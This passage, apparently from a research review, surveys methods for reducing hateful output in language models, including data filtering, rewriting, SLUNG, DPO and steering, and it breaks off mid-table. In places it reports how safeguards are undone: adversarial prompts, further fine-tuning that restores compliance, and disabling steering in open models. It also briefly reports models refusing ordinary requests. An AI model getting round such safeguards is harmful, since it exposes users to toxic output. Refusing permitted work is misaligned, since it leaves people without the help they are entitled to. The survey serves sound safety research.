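For the main test, they trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They compared IF-Guide with the two usual data filters, a behaviour-training method called DPO, and a guided-decoding method called RAD. The results below are for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The first column uses ratings from Detoxify, and the second uses ratings from a classifier trained to recognize subtler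 hostility, such as stereotyping.

| Method | Toxic | Subtly toxic | Perplexity | Correct last words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | 27.8% | not given | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

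IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most by both measures, although its lead over RAD was much smaller for subtle toxicity. Combining the two cut the first figure to 2 per cent. The last column comes from a test in which the model predicts the final word of a story passage.

Using IF-Guide during pretraining considerably reduces a model's quality. Pythia-1B trained this way predicted ordinary text worse than an untreated model less than half its size, which had a perplexity of 20.8. Coalson and colleagues expect the loss to shrink with more training data, but they lacked the resources to test this. When they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, perplexity rose by no more than 0.5 per cent, and toxicity still fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its former level. Applying IF-Guide after pretraining therefore looks like the better choice.

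The quality tests used only text that Detoxify had rated harmless, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at writing a convincing bigot for other characters to mock. Detoxify was also used both to choose the examples that guided the method and to score the result, which probably makes the first toxicity column look better than it should.

Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Several shortcuts, including scoring with a smaller model, cut this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, scoring 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3's training set, would take 112,500 hours on one chip, or nearly five days on a thousand chips.

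In the blog post, IF-Guide would ideally select "disgusting freaks" and the words on either side. The model would learn not to produce that insult, but it would still learn the writer's reply, with the insult before it as context. No other method here offers such a good result. But a post with only a few suspicious tokens ranks far below a page of abuse, so IF-Guide might reach its 2 per cent limit before it gets to the post, and leave the insult as ordinary training text. If the toxic examples mention trans people more often than the harmless ones do, the word "trans" could also get a high score, and the model would learn to avoid it.

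### Rewriting toxic passages

Another option is to keep a page and replace its offensive wording. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD). They prompt a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite toxic text without changing its meaning, and they steer the model's word choice as it writes.

The steering method is called soft contrastive decoding. It needs a second, smaller model, which the researchers train on the hateful text until it predicts such text well. Both models then predict each token of the rewrite. If they largely agree, the software changes little. If they disagree, a hateful word is more likely to be coming up, and the software intervenes more strongly. It measures the disagreement, δ, and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

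α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

A disagreement of 0.5, for example, gives a strength of about 0.29. The strength also determines how many tokens the software may suppress. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a strength of 0.29 lets it suppress about 43,000, starting with those the hateful model favours most compared with the rewriting model. For each of these tokens, the software multiplies the hateful model's raw score, ignoring any minus sign, by α and subtracts the result from the rewriting model's score.

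If the rewriting model gives "freaks" a raw score of 8 and the hateful model gives it 10, the new score is 8 − 0.29 × 10, or 5.1. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so "freaks" becomes about 18 times less likely relative to words whose scores are unchanged. It can still appear, which is part of what makes the method "soft". Ordinary contrastive decoding rules out every token below a cut-off and adjusts all the others, and Shao and colleagues found that this often produced nonsense.

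The software generates several rewrites with different amounts of randomness. It scores each one on low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original, weighted equally, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

To test the result, the researchers rewrote a collection of hateful statements and further trained four existing models on the new versions. They then prompted the models with ToxiGen statements about minority groups. The table shows the results for GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The toxicity column again counts prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. "Variety" is the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the output, and the last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

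| Method | Toxic | Perplexity of output | Variety | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 17.5 | 0.43 | 31.8% |
| LM-Steer | 42% | 19.4 | 0.42 | 29.7% |
| DExperts | 48% | 18.1 | 0.44 | 30.8% |
| UniDetox | 42% | 11.3 | 0.33 | 31.6% |
| HSPD | 18% | 21.5 | 0.22 | 30.8% |

LM-Steer and DExperts change a model's output during generation, while UniDetox trains the model on specially generated text. The paper's abstract reports a fall in toxicity from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the result of the best competing methods. Compared with the untreated model, toxicity fell by two thirds. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 59 to 16 per cent.

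Variety fell by half in GPT2-XL, which is a large loss for comedy. In Llama 2, the perplexity of the output more than doubled, from 7.5 to 18.4, meaning that the text was much less predictable to the model used to score it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can make writing formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotional force. They had no human readers judge the rewrites.

Soft contrastive decoding produced most of the improvement. When the researchers used only the instruction to rewrite, 48 per cent of prompts still led to toxic output. Adding soft contrastive decoding reduced this to 26 per cent, with almost no change in how closely the rewrites matched the originals. However, it made almost no difference when a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, did the rewriting, so a developer with a strong model may gain little from it.

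The experiment also doesn't show what HSPD would achieve in pretraining. The models were trained on a collection made up entirely of rewritten hateful text, whereas hateful pages make up a tiny share of a web corpus. A developer would first have to find the passages to rewrite, probably with one of the error-prone classifiers described above, and then run two models to produce several versions of each.

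HSPD might turn the blog post into something like this:

> The week I updated my passport, a man on the night bus told me he did not agree with trans women. I have had six years to think of a reply. I had a ticket and a seat, and I wasn't the one shouting at strangers. Trans women are mostly tired and want to get home.

The insult is gone, but the reply no longer makes sense. A polite disagreement doesn't explain why someone would need six years to answer, and the line about shouting now refers to nothing.

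Rewriting can also leave the prejudice in place. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared rewriting with deletion on a training set of about 100 million words, which included subtitles, children's books and speech to children. About 3.4 per cent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. In one version a Llama model rewrote those sentences, and in another the researchers deleted them. They then trained a small model on each version and checked how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite.

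Deleting the toxic sentences reduced this bias substantially but made the model's grasp of language slightly worse. Rewriting them improved its grasp of language slightly but barely reduced the bias. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered quality equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences had contributed to the stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the Llama model introduced its own biases. Llama may also have kept stereotypes because it was instructed to preserve each sentence's meaning. Their models fill in missing words and don't write dialogue, so the results only suggest a possible problem for sitcom writing.

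### Who gets removed

Filters remove text by or about some groups at a higher rate than others. The best-known early evidence comes from Dodge and colleagues, who used a model trained on tweets to guess the dialect of each page, then counted how many pages in each dialect C4's word list had deleted.

| Most likely dialect | Pages deleted |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
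| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07 per cent of C4's pages were in African American English. The dialect model may have mistaken some informal pages for this dialect, but such errors are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference. The list also removed pages containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" more often than pages containing words for racial or ethnic groups. In a small sample of deleted pages, 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web text.

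Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested newer filters. They took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and searched them for the names of people listed in the database Wikidata. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter would remove.

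| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Most of these filters removed mentions of women at clearly higher rates than mentions of men, though Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. Pornography is part of the reason, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Many developers would be happy to remove those pages.

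The effect on the whole training set is also small. C4's word list would reduce women's share of the mentions from 21.5 per cent to about 21.2 per cent. Women's existing underrepresentation on the web contributes far more to the imbalance than the filter does. But the study counted only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure the effect on ordinary people such as the blogger.

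*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) examined mentions of groups as well as named people. The audit tested four data filters on sentences from about 103,000 web pages: C4's list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit forums. It also tested three guardrails, models that developers use to check prompts and output. The table gives the flag rates for C4's list and the guardrails.

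| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show that C4's list would delete three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. This selection also makes the filters' rates hard to interpret. Suppose the filters together flag 100 sentences about one group and 20 about another, and the word list flags 50 and 16 of these. Its rate is then 50 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second, although it flagged about three times as many sentences about the first. The guardrails' rates are more informative because the guardrails weren't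 used to select the sentences. They suggest that, among sentences a filter has already flagged, guardrails are more likely to flag those that mention a transgender person. The sentences may also have differed in other ways, such as how many of them were sexual.

The rates were most extreme for mentions of Central Americans. C4's list flagged 99 per cent of these sentences and Llama Guard flagged 96 per cent, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8 per cent. The two high rates suggest that most of the sentences came from one kind of page, perhaps sexual advertising, and were not flagged because of the word "Guatemalan" itself.

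Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those flagged by a filter and 91.3 per cent of those flagged by a guardrail. One described a film's characters as "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". One of the students' reasons for keeping a sentence was that it gave first-person testimony about hate, which would also apply to the blog post.

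The two percentages overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are harder than average. The students agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.46 out of 1. Even so, human readers would not overrule a precise filter nine times out of ten, however difficult the sample.

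The filters also missed some harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and unfair representation. Many of these were probably harmless, since the students often overruled the guardrails.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't check which of these methods a developer has used. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and training sets, from BERT to models released in late 2024, to find out how the developers had dealt with harmful text. The reports for DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova, among others, didn't mention a method. Those for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo described toxicity classifiers, some in much more detail than others. Google's report on Gemma says only that the company used "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality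 content". It doesn't give the rules, the thresholds or the amount of text removed.

OLMo's developers published its training set, Dolma, along with the code for its filters, and tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier treat this as an exception. They say developers published more about their filters for a few years after critics drew attention to the problem around 2021, then turned to behaviour training and disclosed less. Their survey ends before the open models of 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show whether this has changed.

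Without such details, a comedy writer who finds that a model can't voice a trans character convincingly has no way to tell whether a filter removed the relevant pages, later training discouraged the subject, or the web always had too few of those pages.

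## What training on filtered text changes in a model

The argument for filtering out hateful text is that a model writes the kind of text it was trained on, so deleting hateful pages should stop it from writing hateful dialogue, and losing those pages should do little harm. Researchers can test each step by pretraining the same model on several versions of a training set and comparing the results. Every version needs its own pretraining run, so the experiments that measure toxicity mostly use models of one to two billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

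### Fewer toxic continuations from filtered text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports the largest early experiment of this kind, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. For the toxicity tests, the researchers started with a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the usual word list. They deleted every page that Perspective API scored above a threshold, pretrained a model on the rest, and repeated this with lower and lower thresholds. They also trained one model on a copy with only the *least* toxic pages removed.

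The two prompt columns below give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For the recognition column, the researchers trained each model further on labelled examples and tested it on posts designed to fool hate speech classifiers.

| Pages deleted | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Hate recognition (out of 100) | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
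| Least toxic pages | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 85.7 | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 84.2 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 83.9 | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 82.8 | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 81.9 | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 75.6 | −2.7% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output but came nowhere near eliminating it. The strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the training text, and the model trained on the rest still wrote something toxic for one harmless prompt in five. Perspective also scored the output, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of hostility it tends to miss.

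Toxic output didn't simply follow the amount of toxic text, either. It rose by 7 to 11 per cent when the researchers deleted low-quality pages from C4, and by about 10 per cent when they deleted the highest-quality pages instead. Deleting low-quality pages may leave a higher proportion of toxic text in the data, but that can't explain why deleting the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output.

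They also removed one type of source at a time from The Pile. Toxic output fell by 6.2 per cent without books and rose by 4.2 per cent without Wikipedia. It rose by only 0.4 per cent without a group that contained film and video subtitles, chat logs, emails and text from social news sites. That group makes up only about 1 per cent of The Pile, so a large effect was unlikely. Still, a developer who deleted the subtitles to make a model less toxic would have lost a source of dialogue for no measurable benefit.

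Some prejudice comes from text that no toxicity filter would remove. In the small training set that Trhlik and colleagues used, words for men were twice as common as words for women. The researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender swapped, which made the set 59 per cent larger. The resulting model preferred stereotyped sentences less often than the original model did, and with enough training its grasp of language was nearly as good. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences reduced the bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from swapping the genders.

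### The cost of a strict filter

The best-known objection to filtering comes from the recognition results, which suggest that a model that has seen little hateful text is worse at spotting it. The evidence is clearest for the strictest filter, which lowered the score on the hardest test by 8.6 points, and weaker for milder filters. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* gives the unfiltered C4 model's results in two tables, and the scores on the same tests differ by up to 1.9 points. A drop of 2.3 points at a threshold of 0.5 is barely larger than that. The small drops follow the same pattern in C4 and The Pile, so they are probably real, but a developer might well accept them in return for a 35 per cent fall in toxic output.

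Question answering also got worse, although the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that deleted 54 per cent of C4 slightly improved question answering. Which pages a filter deletes also matters. Pages with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as the average page in C4, and the quality classifier rated them above pages with low toxicity scores.

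### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, arguing that a model exposed to more toxic text is easier to steer away from it. Developers, they argued, should therefore judge a training set by how the model behaves after all its training, not by what it writes straight after pretraining.

Their explanation depends on how models store concepts. A model converts the text it has read into long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with an entanglement score:

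Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The score is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for football, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at writing about football.

The researchers first tried this in a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. In a model of that size, at least one pattern must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Patterns that were rare in the training text were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8. By analogy, toxicity should be badly entangled in a model trained on very little toxic text.

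In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained billion-parameter models of the OLMo-1B design on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the C4 text the same and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice.

Including 4chan posts in the training data made toxicity easier to detect inside the model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. The classifiers' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher when 4chan made up 25 per cent of the model's training data than when it was left out. The gain was small, but more heads also had highly accurate classifiers, which matters because the steering method adjusts only the 30 best heads.

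They then tried several ways to reduce the models' toxicity, including steering and DPO. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. DPO is the behaviour-training method also used in the IF-Guide comparison. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of −log p on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, web prompts | Loss |
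| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
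| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. The difference was greatest on the ToxiGen prompts, where weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the C4 model and harmed its predictions much less. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the C4 model's.

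On web prompts, the advantage from steering is much less convincing. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model did similar damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88) and produced similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3). Strong steering of the 4chan model lowered toxicity further but raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25, which would probably be noticeable in a script.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives better evidence for the claim. Including the 4chan posts in the training data lowered toxicity on web prompts after DPO from 29.7 to 13.0, with almost no change in the loss. When the researchers instead trained the models on examples of good replies, including the posts lowered the score only from 28.0 to 25.8.

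Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the C4 model and 38.5 per cent on the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

A larger difficulty is that the experiment used much more toxic text than an ordinary web crawl contains. Mendu and colleagues found that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of web pages promote hate or violence, while the smallest non-zero share of 4chan text in the experiment was 5 per cent. The results suggest that a large amount of toxic text can help later training, but they don't show that deleting the hateful pages from an ordinary crawl does any harm. Adding 4chan is also risky for developers who publish their models, because anyone who downloads one can turn off the steering and get a more toxic model than training on C4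 alone would have produced.

### Reading an insult without learning to repeat it

A model may need to see hateful text in training to recognize it, but it doesn't necessarily have to learn to generate it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes SLUNG, a method for training the first ability without the second. A classifier marks the risky passages in the training text. The model still uses the marked tokens as context for what follows, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them.

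One version of the method sets the penalty for a marked token to zero. Another discourages the model from producing the token by setting the penalty to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. This penalty is 0.01 when p is 1 per cent and 2.3 when p is 90 per cent. The penalty for every other token remains −log p.

In the restaurant scene with Walter the landlord, the model would process his line "Immigrants are dirty and they steal" but wouldn't be trained to predict it. It would be trained to predict the owner's reply about the wallet, and it could do that better by using what Walter said.

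Wang and colleagues tested the method on an almost fully pretrained OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered its training text for toxicity. They replaced about 5 per cent of the last four billion tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the developers' filter. Ordinary training on these documents made the model better at recognizing toxic comments but made its output more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG improved recognition even more and led to much less toxic output than ordinary training. The advantage remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

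The researchers also trained a model on only the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents. It got no better at recognizing toxicity, so practice with Reddit's style was not enough. This is the clearest evidence that exposure to toxic text itself helps a model recognize it. It also shows that a developer can get much of that benefit without the usual increase in toxic output.

The document filter in the experiment also removed text that the classifier rated harmless. Sentences with that rating contained 97 million of the 212 million tokens in the rejected Reddit documents.

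SLUNG has a drawback for comedy, because a model that is never trained to produce a bigot's lines may write an unconvincing bigot. Wang and colleagues did not test fiction, but they found that a model trained with a penalty on marked tokens was worse at predicting *harmless* Reddit posts than one trained to ignore those tokens, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1. The penalty may have pushed the model away from informal writing in general.

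### Rewriting, refusals and warning labels

Developers can also change the training text about a harmful subject. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a Llama model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm they described. One page about a 1920 postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture and the parent explains racism.

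The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model wrote text, the software compared several continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to a warning tag.

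The researchers pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on these materials and gave them behaviour training, after which all the models refused almost every harmful request. They then trained the models on school maths problems, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
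| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added as well | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model can't learn to handle harmful material it has never seen. But the filter in that row kept only pages that scored 0, so it removed far more than hateful pages. The lower rows are also hard to interpret as evidence that exposure helps, because those models trained on a lot of added text about refusing, and a model that has read thousands of refusals will refuse more often. The most useful result for developers may be that the model complied with about 30 per cent of the requests, instead of 8 per cent, when the researchers introduced the tags only after pretraining.

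The experiment measured whether a model would help with harmful requests, including fraud and hacking as well as discrimination, so it provides little evidence about hate in a sitcom. A prompt for a stand-up set is not a harmful request, and a model could pass this test and still write a routine like Larry Feinberg's.

The added text could also affect fiction. To make the refusals more varied, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. The model therefore read many scenes in which one character explains to another why a request is wrong. If it picked up that pattern, it might write sitcom characters who lecture each other. The researchers didn't test this, and they describe the effect on harmless requests inconsistently. In the introduction they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but in a later test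 with 300 harmless requests they found no increase.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than tendencies

Deletion worked much better in an experiment on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject and as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even with 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens. A few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

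O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering removes knowledge but not tendencies. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work them out. Abusing someone takes no specialized knowledge. A model can learn about immigrants from the news and the word "dirty" from laundry advice, and it can then combine the two.

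They present this as speculation, but they tested it on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to being trained to comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably more likely to follow examples of a chatbot complying when these were put in the prompt.

This test again measured compliance with harmful requests rather than hate speech, and it involved people deliberately trying to attack a model. The 2023 experiment found that filtered models wrote less toxic text when nobody was attacking them, which is what a sitcom producer mainly needs. The two results are compatible because filtering can make hateful dialogue rarer without making it difficult to bring back.

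Hate speech also includes some specific knowledge, such as obscure slurs and coded phrases that only members of one forum understand. A model that has never seen these terms is unlikely to invent them. If the distinction is right, filtering the training data should remove this vocabulary quite durably but leave the model able to insult people in ordinary words. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

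### Filtering single tokens of medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether a model has to know about a subject to respond properly when it comes up. They filtered medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using a classifier to mark individual medical tokens. In one version, the model read those tokens but didn't learn to predict them, as in SLUNG, and in another, a placeholder replaced them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

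Filtering tokens removed medical ability with less damage to related subjects than deleting whole documents, and it became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for whole-document deletion. One filtered model's output included the false statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

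The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The version that had the medical tokens in its input during training refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

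A model without medical knowledge therefore still learned how to behave when medicine came up. This counts against the claim that a model must train on harmful material before it can learn to refuse it. But Rathi and Radford explain why the result may not apply to toxicity. Their model only had to detect unfamiliar words. A model trained without toxic passages has still seen most of the words in them, so it can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize hate.

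In another of their tests, the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Comedy needs that kind of finer distinction, which is a further reason for caution. A model writing the restaurant scene would have to tell Walter's prejudice from his daughter's imitation of it, even though the words are the same. A model that could only detect a forbidden subject would treat both characters alike.

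### Could large models do without filters?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether developers need filters at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each, often repeating the same text many times. The strictest filter kept only 2.1 per cent of the sample. Filtered text produced better models when computing power was limited, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version.

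Large models seem able to keep poor text from interfering with what they learn from good text. In one experiment, adding documents whose words were in random order made a small model worse but eventually improved a larger one. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model has no context to tell whether the text is scrambled. A large model might similarly keep hateful rants separate from ordinary dialogue when the context makes the difference clear. That would fit the idea that models can represent toxicity as a distinct direction, but the experiment didn't test it.

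Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted three collections of fairly clean text and how they scored on standard tests such as science questions, but did not measure toxicity. Their filters mainly checked for English, repetition and good writing, not hate. Better prediction doesn't show that a model is less toxic, since predicting web text well includes predicting its hateful phrases. In the 2023 experiment, the model trained on C4 without its least toxic pages answered questions better and also wrote more toxic text.

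Developers are also far from using enough computing for the result to apply to the whole web. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times the size of the runs projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

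## Training and steering a model away from hateful output

Pretraining a large model again is too expensive to be a routine fix for hateful dialogue. Most developers instead train the existing model further to change its behaviour, or adjust its word choices as it generates text. Both approaches can make toxic text much rarer, but the model seems to retain much of what it learned in pretraining.

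### Learning from pairs of replies

In preference training, a common kind of behaviour training, each example contains a prompt, two replies and a label marking the better reply. For a sitcom, the prompt might be "Walter opens the menu and says". The preferred reply could be "Are the dumplings still good?" and the rejected one "These people can't cook." The label can come from a person or a classifier.

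Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. Let P be the preferred reply's current probability divided by its probability in the copy, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected reply. The penalty for the pair is

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. At the start, P and N are both 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the penalty falls to 0.55.

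The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred reply became 20 times as likely and the likelihood of the rejected one didn't change. DPO rewards a wider gap between the likelihoods of the two replies, and its formula doesn't require the hateful reply to become impossible.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was generated while a classifier steered GPT-2 towards toxicity. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

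The researchers then looked at the model's neurons, small units that become active when the text so far fits a certain pattern and make certain words more likely. Some of GPT-2's neurons mainly promoted insults and swear words. DPO hardly changed these neurons or any other part of the model, but its many tiny changes to earlier layers altered the signals that reached the neurons, so they became active less often.

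To check this, Lee and colleagues took seven of the model's 98,304 neurons and made them ten times as sensitive. Average toxicity went back up to 0.458, and perplexity didn't get worse. DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them. For example, when the prompt is "Holy", the untreated model's most likely next word is a swear word. After DPO it is "cow", but the swear word is still the fourth most likely.

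A later paper that Lee co-wrote, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrected part of this account. The team took four models that had not had DPO and set the activity of only their 256 most toxic neurons to its post-DPO level. This reproduced between 2.5 per cent (in Gemma 2 2B) and 24 per cent (in GPT-2 Medium) of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it.

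The two findings are compatible because turning up a few neurons can bring toxicity back even if turning down a few is not enough to remove it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model might expose them.

### An attempt at erasure

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. Their method, REPO, also uses pairs of replies. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity at each token to learn to tell toxic replies from harmless ones, while training changes the model so that the classifier fails. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from this activity, so if the activity is the same for both replies, the model continues the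 toxic one as it would the harmless one. A penalty keeps its predictions for the harmless replies close to the original model's.

The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back. These are average toxicity scores for GPT-2 Medium on web prompts:

| Stage | DPO | REPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
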